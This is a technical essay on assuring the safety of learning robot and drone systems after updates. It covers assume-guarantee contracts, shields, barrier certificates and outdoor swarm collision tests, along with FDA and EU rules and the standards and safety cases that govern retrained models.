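In a contract, each agent guarantees something about its own behaviour and assumes that the others keep their guarantees. Engineers check each agent against its guarantee, then show that the guarantees together imply the behaviour they want from the group.

Suppose two drones fly in line at 10 m/s. The leader guarantees never to brake harder than 5 m/s², so it always needs at least 10 m to stop. The follower assumes this and guarantees to keep a gap of 6 m, react within 0.5 s and brake at 5 m/s², so it stops within 15 m. If the leader brakes at its limit of 5 m/s², the drones end up at least 1 m apart.

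| What changes | Leader stops in | Follower stops in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 m | 15 m | 1 m apart |
| An update teaches the leader to brake at 10 m/s² | 5 m | 15 m | collision at 6.3 m/s |
| A background update delays the follower by 0.19 s | 10 m | 16.9 m | collision at 3 m/s |

A test of the leader alone would record the first update as an improvement, because the drone now stops in half the distance. The follower hasn't changed at all, but its proof has lost an assumption. In the last row neither drone's model needs to change, since merely running the update takes the time that the follower promised to react in. (The 0.19 s comes from the earlier scheduling example.)

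In practice, the contract is useful mainly because it shows what to recheck. If an update to the leader can't affect its braking, the follower's proof still holds. A fixed limiter outside the learned model could also cap the leader's braking at 5 m/s² through every update, but the leader then couldn't brake harder for a real obstacle.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) used contracts to build shields, which block dangerous actions, for a simulated line of cars. Each car had to stay less than 200 m behind the next without touching it. No shield can guarantee this for a middle car alone, because the car behind might ram it and leave it out of control. Each car's shield therefore relies on the assumption that the car behind won't hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The rearmost car has no car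 behind it, so the chain of assumptions ends there. If the assumptions were circular, two agents could violate their guarantees together while each agent's proof remained formally correct.

Computing a separate shield for each car took far less time than computing a joint one. A joint shield for three cars was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the maximum gap was cut to 50 m, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 m, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and the researchers reused it for every car in a line of ten. The shielded cars never crashed in the evaluation. Cars that learned without shields crashed in many runs despite a heavy penalty, and the policy with the best score kept very short gaps at the risk of a crash.

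The researchers had to find the guarantees by hand, which they call an art. Their cars also measure distances exactly and choose among three accelerations once a second. Contracts for real systems need many more conditions. *ScenicProver* (2025), for example, combines contracts with probability bounds from simulation, and its drone example treats camera-based positioning as reliable only in horizontal winds of up to 6 m/s.

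### Sharing a safety margin

The safety filters described earlier keep a margin from shrinking too fast. Between two moving robots, the margin depends on both of them. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, limit the speed at which two robots may approach each other to

$$v_{close} \le \sqrt{2\,(a_i+a_j)\,(d-D_s)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two robots, $D_s$ the separation they must keep, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ their maximum accelerations. If two drones can each brake at 5 m/s², detect each other at 8 m and must stay 0.8 m apart, they can close at up to 12 m/s, or 6 m/s each. The method then divides the responsibility in proportion to the robots' accelerations, which gives a more agile robot more freedom and lets each robot filter its own commands without a central computer.

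This division is also a contract, and an update can break it. If a gentler controller or a heavier load cuts one drone's braking to 3 m/s², that drone needs 6 m to stop from 6 m/s. The other still needs 3.6 m, so they need 9.6 m in total but have only 8 m. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt describe a version in which robots estimate their neighbours' limits from local measurements. Presumably a robot can't measure how well a neighbour brakes until it has seen that neighbour brake.

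A robot can enforce such conditions only for neighbours it can sense or receive messages from. *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies* (2026) therefore adds a condition that keeps the communication network connected as the robots move. Too many conditions can leave a robot with no command that satisfies them all. In *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019), the robots then slow to a stop. This prevents a collision but can leave them blocking one another, like the three robotaxis in the dead-end street.

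*Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier et al., 2026) covers groups that agents join and leave. Its filter adds up how far each agent is from safety and makes the total fall. In a line of cars, one car may therefore give up some spacing so that another can recover. When a car requests to join the line, the software predicts the next few seconds. It accepts the car only if any temporary violation stays within the agreed limits and the line can return to safety.

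In a simulation of 40 cars, two started in contact with the cars ahead and every controller commanded strong acceleration, but the filter overrode the commands and restored safe spacing. As with other safety filters, retraining a controller wouldn't invalidate the proof, but the proof assumes a perfect model of how the cars move. In a test with four miniature race cars, one approached too fast from behind and temporarily pushed the spacing below its limit before the line recovered. The researchers switched off the joining rule and ran the calculations centrally for this test, so it supports the filter's design more than its distributed use. An updated car could perhaps apply to rejoin the line like a newcomer, so that the others could refuse it.

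### Eight drones outdoors

Drones can also avoid collisions by telling one another where they might be in the next few seconds. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) developed a method for this in *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*. It uses reachable sets, which contain every state a system could be in within a given time. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) adapted the method for eight small quadrotors and flew them outdoors. Such tests are rare, and of the 330 recent papers on robot swarms that they surveyed, 8% included outdoor experiments and 1% involved flying more than three drones.

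Each drone carried a Raspberry Pi 4 and a low-power radio, and repeated the following steps every 0.5 s:

1. It estimated its position and velocity, allowing for errors of 1.5 m and 1.5 m/s.
2. It calculated a box containing every place it could be in the next 4 s.
3. It broadcast the box and the time at which the box would expire.
4. It compared its own box with each one it received, ignoring any that had expired. If two boxes overlapped, it braked and hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear.

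The software first calculates a box that is too large, then tightens it by dividing the 4 s into smaller steps. In one example, two drones' boxes overlapped after 1 ms of computing but not after 50 ms. Too little computing time therefore causes false alarms rather than missed collisions.

To test the method, Phillips and colleagues interrupted a tracking mission and sent all the drones to the same point at the same altitude. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 s ahead, and avoided them all. The researchers also give 140 as the total number of flights by individual drones. If the 140 attempts were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, by the rule of three. However, only six flights had all eight drones in the air. If each of those counts as one trial, the failure rate could be as high as 39%.

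The "reachable" box also leaves out some positions that a drone could reach, because the motion model assumes that the drone keeps its current velocity, apart from the allowance for error. By the stated figures, the box extends 7.5 m to either side of the drone's course. A drone that accelerated sideways at 5 m/s² would leave its box after about 1.7 s. Each drone sends a new box every 0.5 s, but in the second phase of flights the slowest message took almost 2.8 s to arrive, so a neighbour could be checking a box that the drone had already left.

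The flights therefore verified collision avoidance only for drones that fly fairly straight and can stop and hover. None of the drones was learning. Retraining a drone's controller wouldn't affect how the drone calculates its box, but if the new controller turned more sharply, the drone would leave the box sooner. The flights also didn't test whether the mission succeeds if the drones keep stopping, or whether a larger swarm would develop jams or waves of braking.

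### How many drones could it handle?

Phillips and colleagues calculate that each drone's computer could cope with a swarm of 3,968. In each period $T_v$, a drone calculates and encodes its own box, then decodes and checks one from every other drone. If its own box takes time $t_{own}$ and each received box takes $t_{msg}$, the largest swarm is

$$N = \frac{T_v - t_{own}}{t_{msg}} + 1$$

The table applies this formula to the longest times they measured, with a period of 0.5 s. Encoding takes a negligible time.

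| Task | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating the drone's own box | 16 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Decoding one received box | 0.13 ms | 0.072 ms |
| Checking it for overlap | 0.012 ms | 0.71 ms |
| Largest swarm | 3,409 | 633 |

The published estimate of 3,968 uses the first-phase timings, although the rounded values in the paper give 3,409. Between the phases, the researchers cut the longest box calculation time to just above the 5 ms target. But the overlap check took about 60 times as long in the second phase, and a drone repeats it for every neighbour. With the second-phase timings, the limit is about 630 drones.

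The radio would fail well before that, as Phillips and colleagues point out. With eight drones sending 16 messages a second in total, each drone received on average only about 60% of the messages it should have. A swarm of 633 would send 1,266 a second over the same shared channel. If each message occupied the channel for 4 ms, only 125 would fit into 0.5 s, even with the drones taking turns perfectly and never relaying a message. These radios had no fixed turns and sent messages first come, first served, so messages would begin to interfere with one another in a much smaller swarm, however fast the processor.

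### Lost messages

Phillips and colleagues conclude that if 40% of messages are lost, five attempts give a 99% chance of getting a warning through, because the chance of losing five in a row is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. This is correct only if the losses are independent. Suppose a link fails completely for 20% of the time, for several seconds at a stretch, and loses 25% of messages otherwise. The average loss is still 40%, but all five messages fail about 20% of the time. Radio losses often come in bursts, for example when a drone's body blocks its antenna or many drones send at once.

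They also derive how often the drones must send. When a collision first comes within the look-ahead time $T$, a drone sends its first box, which arrives after a delay $\tau_b$. Four more boxes follow, one per period, and the last must arrive before the collision. Their last step before the result amounts to

$$0 = T - \tau_b - 4T_v \quad\Rightarrow\quad T_v = \frac{T-\tau_b}{4}$$

The paper prints $(\tau_b + T)/4$ instead. The plus sign must be a mistake, because it would let drones send less often as delays grew.

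Even the corrected formula is too optimistic, because it counts a warning as in time even if it arrives at the moment of impact. A drone flying at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² has to start braking at least 1 s before it would reach the collision point. The last two columns of the table allow for this and use the actual period of 0.5 s, still assuming independent losses.

| Delay | Longest period for five messages, corrected | As printed | Messages in time to brake | Chance that at least one arrives |
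|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s (typical) | 0.88 s | 1.13 s | 6 | 99.6% |
| 2.77 s (longest measured) | 0.31 s | 1.69 s | 1 | 60% |

The wrong sign didn't endanger these flights, because a period of 0.5 s is short enough at typical delays. An engineer who used the printed formula for a slower radio could choose a dangerously long period.

A practical rule would be for a drone to brake when the newest box from a neighbour expires. At typical delays, that happens only after seven lost messages in a row, and the rule would also catch a drone whose radio had failed completely. Braking whenever a neighbour's message is missing would be more cautious, but the drone would hardly ever move. With seven neighbours and independent losses, all seven messages arrive in only about 3% of periods.

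### Groups that keep learning

Some recent methods verify groups of neural networks but not their learning. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents a method for proving properties of several networks that act over time and remember earlier observations. The proof covers fixed networks, so retraining one of them requires a new proof.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes how to keep agents safe while they learn by using shields that limit their actions. Its simplest example can be pictured as two robots at a doorway. Each can wait or go, and the only unsafe combination is for both to go. Without a guarantee about the other robot, each robot's shield has to forbid going, so both wait forever. If the second robot's contract requires it always to wait, the first robot's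 shield can allow the first robot to go.

The agents' contracts may depend on one another in a circle, because the software checks all the promises together. It starts with every combination of states in a finite model and removes those in which an agent has broken its promise. Then it removes every state from which no set of permitted actions is guaranteed to keep the group within the remaining states, and repeats this step until nothing changes. If the starting state remains, every combination of permitted actions keeps all the promises. Each agent then gets its own list of permitted actions and needs no central controller.

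The agents can learn any behaviour that stays within those lists. A separate program tries different certified contracts and favours those that earn the team the most reward. In the largest tests, the search covered up to 12,001 contracts and certified up to 390 of them. In three of the six simulated tasks, ordinary shields that made no assumptions about the other agents could not enforce the full safety requirement.

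This is the strongest of the recent results for groups that learn, because the guarantee doesn't depend on what the networks have learned. However, the guarantee needs an exact finite model of the surroundings, which nobody has for a drone outdoors. The agents can also change contracts only between episodes, when the simulation resets. A fleet can't reset in the air, so it would probably have to change contracts on the ground.

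All the agents also have to update together. Suppose the old contract lets the first robot go through a doorway while the second waits, and a new contract makes the first robot always wait and lets the second go. Each contract is safe when both robots follow it. But if the operator releases the new contract in stages and the second robot gets it first, both robots have permission to go. A staged release limits the damage from a bad model, but it can cause a collision if the update changes who gives way.

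*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) sets out conditions for such a change. The old and new versions need compatible states and assumptions that can all hold at once. Existing commitments must carry over, and the matching checks must be in place. Gopinath also proved, using the proof checker Lean, that a group meets its overall specification if every part meets its local obligations and a connecting layer approves each joint step. The specification should include what the group must still be able to do, because two robots that wait forever satisfy any rule against collisions. The proof covers a mathematical model, so engineers would still have to show that the software on each device behaves like that model.

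At the doorway, both robots would have to stop using the old contract before either used the new one. They would need to exchange messages to confirm this, and if a confirmation got lost, both would have to wait for another.

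## What do regulators and standards require when a system changes after approval?

Regulators generally require a new assessment when a developer changes a safety-related model, unless the original approval covered a plan for that change. They can approve one frozen version, approve a set of permitted changes in advance, or require continuing evidence while the system operates. Most rules combine these approaches. US and EU law can both allow devices that retrain themselves, but the developer has to set limits on the changes beforehand and show that each new version stays within them, which is hard on a device that has no labeled data.

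### Approving a frozen version

Aviation regulators mostly approve fixed versions of a system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that finish learning before approval and stay fixed in service. The FAA's roadmap also distinguishes these models from ones that keep learning in service. A developer has to justify the training data, the training process and the finished model, then assess every later release before an aircraft uses it.

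A ban on changing weights in flight doesn't settle every case. A developer could reasonably present LeanTTA as a frozen program, because it carries nothing over from one image to the next. A model that keeps a running average of recent images also has fixed weights, but I would treat that average as part of what must be frozen or bounded.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, accepts a predetermined change control plan as part of a device's application. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain:

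- A description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it must reach. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software installs them automatically, and whether all devices get the same version.
- A modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release procedure.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

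FDA (2025) lists an August 2025 issue as the final version of the guidance. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan binds the manufacturer. A significant change that departs from the plan will probably need a new application, and selling the changed device without one can lead to seizure or an injunction.

FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device include only a few specific, testable changes that keep the device within its intended use. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor under such a plan to reduce false alarms. The new model can predict a patient's instability before it begins, which the old one couldn't do. The manufacturer must submit a new application before offering this as a feature, because the plan contained no test for predictions.

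The agency says it will consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers define guardrails for them. A certified range for each of the model's weights could serve as one guardrail. But none of the six worked examples describes a device that retrains itself, so manufacturers have little guidance for such devices.

Each new version should also be compared with both the original device and the version before it. The comparison with the original can reveal a gradual decline that the other comparison misses. If each update were allowed to be one percentage point worse than the previous version, ten updates could lose ten points without failing a test.

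Mistakes in accepting updates add up when updates are frequent, as errors do in daily monitoring checks, and the guidance doesn't work through this problem. If the acceptance test passes 5% of the updates that bring no improvement, a device that proposes one such update every night will install about 18 a year, and some of them will be harmful. Nightly updates therefore need a much stricter test, which takes more labelled data.

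The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, has a similar mechanism. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. An unplanned change does count if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, as happened with the delivery robot that avoided the shaded path.

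These obligations do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, one of the main routes into the high-risk category. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only makes a lift's service more efficient would not qualify, but a camera that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger would. If the two share a small board, the efficiency software could still delay the camera, so a developer should assess how both affect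 timing, whatever their intended purposes.

### Requiring evidence during operation

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check whether it still complies. FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and effectiveness as they make changes under a plan, and asks whether they have criteria for rolling an update back. FDA has not yet settled its rules for newer kinds of model. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI, asking, among other things, how to monitor them after release. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

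The European Union's main law for factory robots and other machines is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, according to the trade association AREA (2026). It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how that behaviour is meant to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year, and log new versions of safety software for five years.

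The requirement about movement space suits a learning system well, because a fixed limiter or a Simplex-style fallback can enforce it whatever the system's weights are. The logs help investigators reconstruct an accident, but they record the detector's decisions without showing whether those decisions were right.

The July 2026 amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk regime. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the amendment's reason, that applying the AI Act and machinery law together might lead to overlaps. Later acts under machinery law are to introduce requirements for machines that match those of the AI Act. White & Case still name machinery as an example for the August 2028 date, despite its removal from the full regime.

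### What the technical standards ask

Standards fill in much of the engineering detail, though none gives a complete method for approving a model that retrains itself.

| Standard | Timing | Training data | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018), road vehicles | upper estimates of execution time; no harmful interference between tasks | no specific rules | analyse the impact of each change, then repeat the affected work |
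| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), AI in road vehicles | builds on ISO 26262 | requirements, checks and maintenance for datasets | monitor in the field and reassess |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), AI and functional safety in general | guidance only | guidance only | guidance only |
| UL 4600 (2023), autonomous products | the developer argues that timing is adequate | the developer argues that the data are adequate | review the safety argument when the system or its surroundings change |

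ISO 26262 also limits how long a vehicle can take to handle a fault. Suppose a fault in a car's detector could cause a crash after 500 ms, and the car needs 200 ms to detect the fault and 250 ms to reach a safe state, leaving a margin of 50 ms. If background training delays fault detection by 60 ms, the car no longer meets the requirement, even if the training never produces a new model. An impact analysis that covers only the new weights would miss this delay.

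The standard works best when engineers can specify the software's behaviour and trace each part to a requirement. Ranjbar and colleagues point out that training data contain too few of the rare failures that matter most for safety, and that large models may exceed their time limits. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the data problem by treating datasets as engineering products with their own requirements and checks.

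TR 5469 is a technical report, so nobody can certify a product against it. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards can cover the first class, the second needs additional methods, and nobody has identified sufficient methods for the third. A detector that retrains on its own predictions is hard to place in the first or second class unless something else limits its actions. The successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

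UL 4600 lets developers choose the technology and set most of the pass criteria, but requires them to present a structured argument that the product is safe. This flexibility suits new methods, though it makes the result depend heavily on how well independent assessors challenge the argument.

These documents give little guidance on groups of agents. ISO 26262 covers the functions of a single vehicle, and UL 4600 calls for a safety case for one product, including its interactions with others. Article 72 of the AI Act requires monitoring to include analysis of interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but doesn't specify how. The FDA distinguishes global updates from local ones, but its impact assessment covers the functions and hardware of one device. The drone that learned to brake twice as hard, and was then hit by the drone behind it, could have complied with a change plan written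 for it alone. Its plan should list the limits that nearby drones rely on, such as maximum braking, and treat a change to any of them as outside the plan.

### One update to an ultrasound scanner

Another hypothetical device in the FDA guidance, an ultrasound scanner, shows how these rules work for a perception model. The scanner highlights possible abnormalities in a patient's shoulder in real time and adjusts its own imaging settings during the scan. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model if the new version is significantly better at both finding abnormalities (sensitivity) and leaving normal images unmarked (specificity).

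The manufacturer first checks that the plan covers the change. The plan covers retraining for better accuracy, but not a new claim about performance in a particular group of children, even if the results support that claim. The manufacturer then collects new images, has experts label them by the method in the protocol, and sets some aside for testing. The test images should generally come from several hospitals that supplied none of the training images.

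Suppose the test set contains 1,000 abnormal and 1,000 normal images, each from a different patient. Because both versions classify the same images, only the images on which they disagree show which is better. If the new version corrects $b$ of the old one's errors and makes $c$ new errors, a standard test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Suppose the plan requires $z$ to exceed 1.64 for both kinds of image. If a version had no real improvement, its $z$ would still exceed 1.64 about 5% of the time for each kind.

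| Candidate | Images | Errors corrected | New errors | $z$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | abnormal | 50 | 20 | 3.6 | pass |
| First | normal | 25 | 20 | 0.7 | fail |
| Second | abnormal | 45 | 20 | 3.1 | pass |
| Second | normal | 40 | 18 | 2.9 | pass |

The first candidate finds 30 more abnormalities and is slightly better on normal images too, but the manufacturer can't release it under this plan. The manufacturer must record the failure, and it would need a new application to relax the pass mark now that it has seen the result. A plan that required better sensitivity and no loss of specificity might have allowed the release, so the pass marks deserve as much attention as the model. The manufacturer should test the second candidate on new images, because it has already learned from the first set.

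Accuracy on recorded images is only part of the evidence. The table shows which evidence I think the manufacturer would have to renew if the retraining changed all the weights but nothing else.

| Evidence | After the update |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | renew, including separate results for adults and children |
| Response time and memory use | repeat on a hot scanner with all its other tasks running |
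| Automatic imaging settings | renew with live scans |
| Thresholds of any runtime monitor | recalibrate for the new weights |
| Proofs about the old weights | renew, unless the new weights lie within a certified range |
| Limits on ultrasound power | keep, if separate hardware enforces them |
| Instructions and performance figures for users | revise |

Live scans are necessary because the model's output changes the settings, which then change the next image, and recorded images don't capture that loop. The pass marks in this example also omit response time, although an alert is of little use once the operator has moved the probe. In another example in the guidance, a cancer-imaging system may become faster if its sensitivity and specificity stay above fixed levels, and the retrained version processes images 20% faster.

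If the second candidate passes every test, the manufacturer documents the change, informs users and releases the new version without submitting another application. It monitors for a rise in missed abnormalities or adverse events, and can restore the previous version if the plan allows it. In the EU, the same plan could keep the retraining from counting as a substantial modification under the AI Act once the Act's rules for medical devices apply. The manufacturer would also have to comply with medical-device law.

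Now suppose each scanner retrained itself overnight on the day's images. One scanner in each of 200 hospitals would produce 73,000 versions a year. The manufacturer could store labelled test images on every scanner and have software check the results against the pass marks, but those images would not represent a hospital's new patients or a worn probe. Experts would have to label recent images from each hospital, and a monthly release tested centrally would then probably be cheaper and better supported. FDA does allow local versions, but in its ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the model for particular sites and also checks each result against patient outcomes.

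### Safety cases and their assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and links each to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence is valid. UL 4600 adds safety performance indicators, measurements with thresholds that show when a claim may no longer hold.

For the drone in the first section, one claim might be that it clears any stationary obstacle by 0.8 m at 10 m/s. The evidence is the swerve formula, and the assumptions are the numbers that go into it.

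| Assumption | Monitor | Could retraining the detector affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's model detects the obstacle at 8 m | compare the first camera detection with radar | yes |
| The command to swerve follows within 0.23 s | a clock on a separate processor | yes, if training or the new model takes processor time |
| The drone can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s² | an accelerometer, during manoeuvres | no |

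The best reason to use this structure is that, like a contract between agents, it shows which claims an update puts in doubt. After retraining, engineers have to renew the evidence for the first two rows but can keep the formula and the motor tests. The October 2026 research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls this local re-assurance. It applies when the new component still meets the obligations that the rest of the system relies on. If an update changes what the component's outputs mean, for example by merging "person" and "cyclist" into one class, several other claims may fail.

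The agenda also argues that certifying a snapshot before release poorly suits systems whose models and surroundings change. It proposes a continuous assurance case, in which data from operation can strengthen, weaken or overturn a claim. For example, a shift in the inputs might leave the system safe but invalidate the tests that set a monitor's threshold. Engineers would then need to renew only the threshold, not the whole case. The agenda warns against merging proofs, test results and field data into one confidence score, because they depend on different assumptions.

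This is a sensible direction, but the agenda includes no worked example of certification. It lists as research problems both the rules for how evidence should change over time and the methods for combining different kinds of evidence. Regulators could require developers to list assumptions and monitors today, but they could not yet rely on a standard procedure for deciding which parts of a case remain valid after an update.

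The main objection to monitoring assumptions is that detecting a failed assumption doesn't make the system safe. Suppose radar detects a pole at 8 m, but the camera's model detects it only at 6 m. The monitor reports that the first assumption has failed, but by then the drone is 0.6 s from the pole. The swerve takes 0.57 s, which leaves the computer only 0.03 s to respond. Slowing to 7.5 m/s at that point would be too late for this pole, though it would make a detection range of 6 m sufficient for the next one.

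An alarm doesn't prove that the drone is in danger. At 5 m/s it needs only 4 m of warning, so recognising the pole at 6 m is soon enough. The drone can also be in danger without an alarm, because the camera and radar readings agree when both miss a thin wire. In an open environment, nobody will have thought to list all the assumptions that matter.

Monitors are still useful despite this objection, but a safety case needs a separate claim about what happens after an alarm. For the pole, the fallback controller could swerve using radar alone. If that takes 75 ms from detection to command, as in Mandaokar and Rinner's system, then once the pole comes into range, the drone can wait at most 0.16 s for the camera to recognise it. The manufacturer would have to show that the fallback meets this limit even while the detector is retraining.
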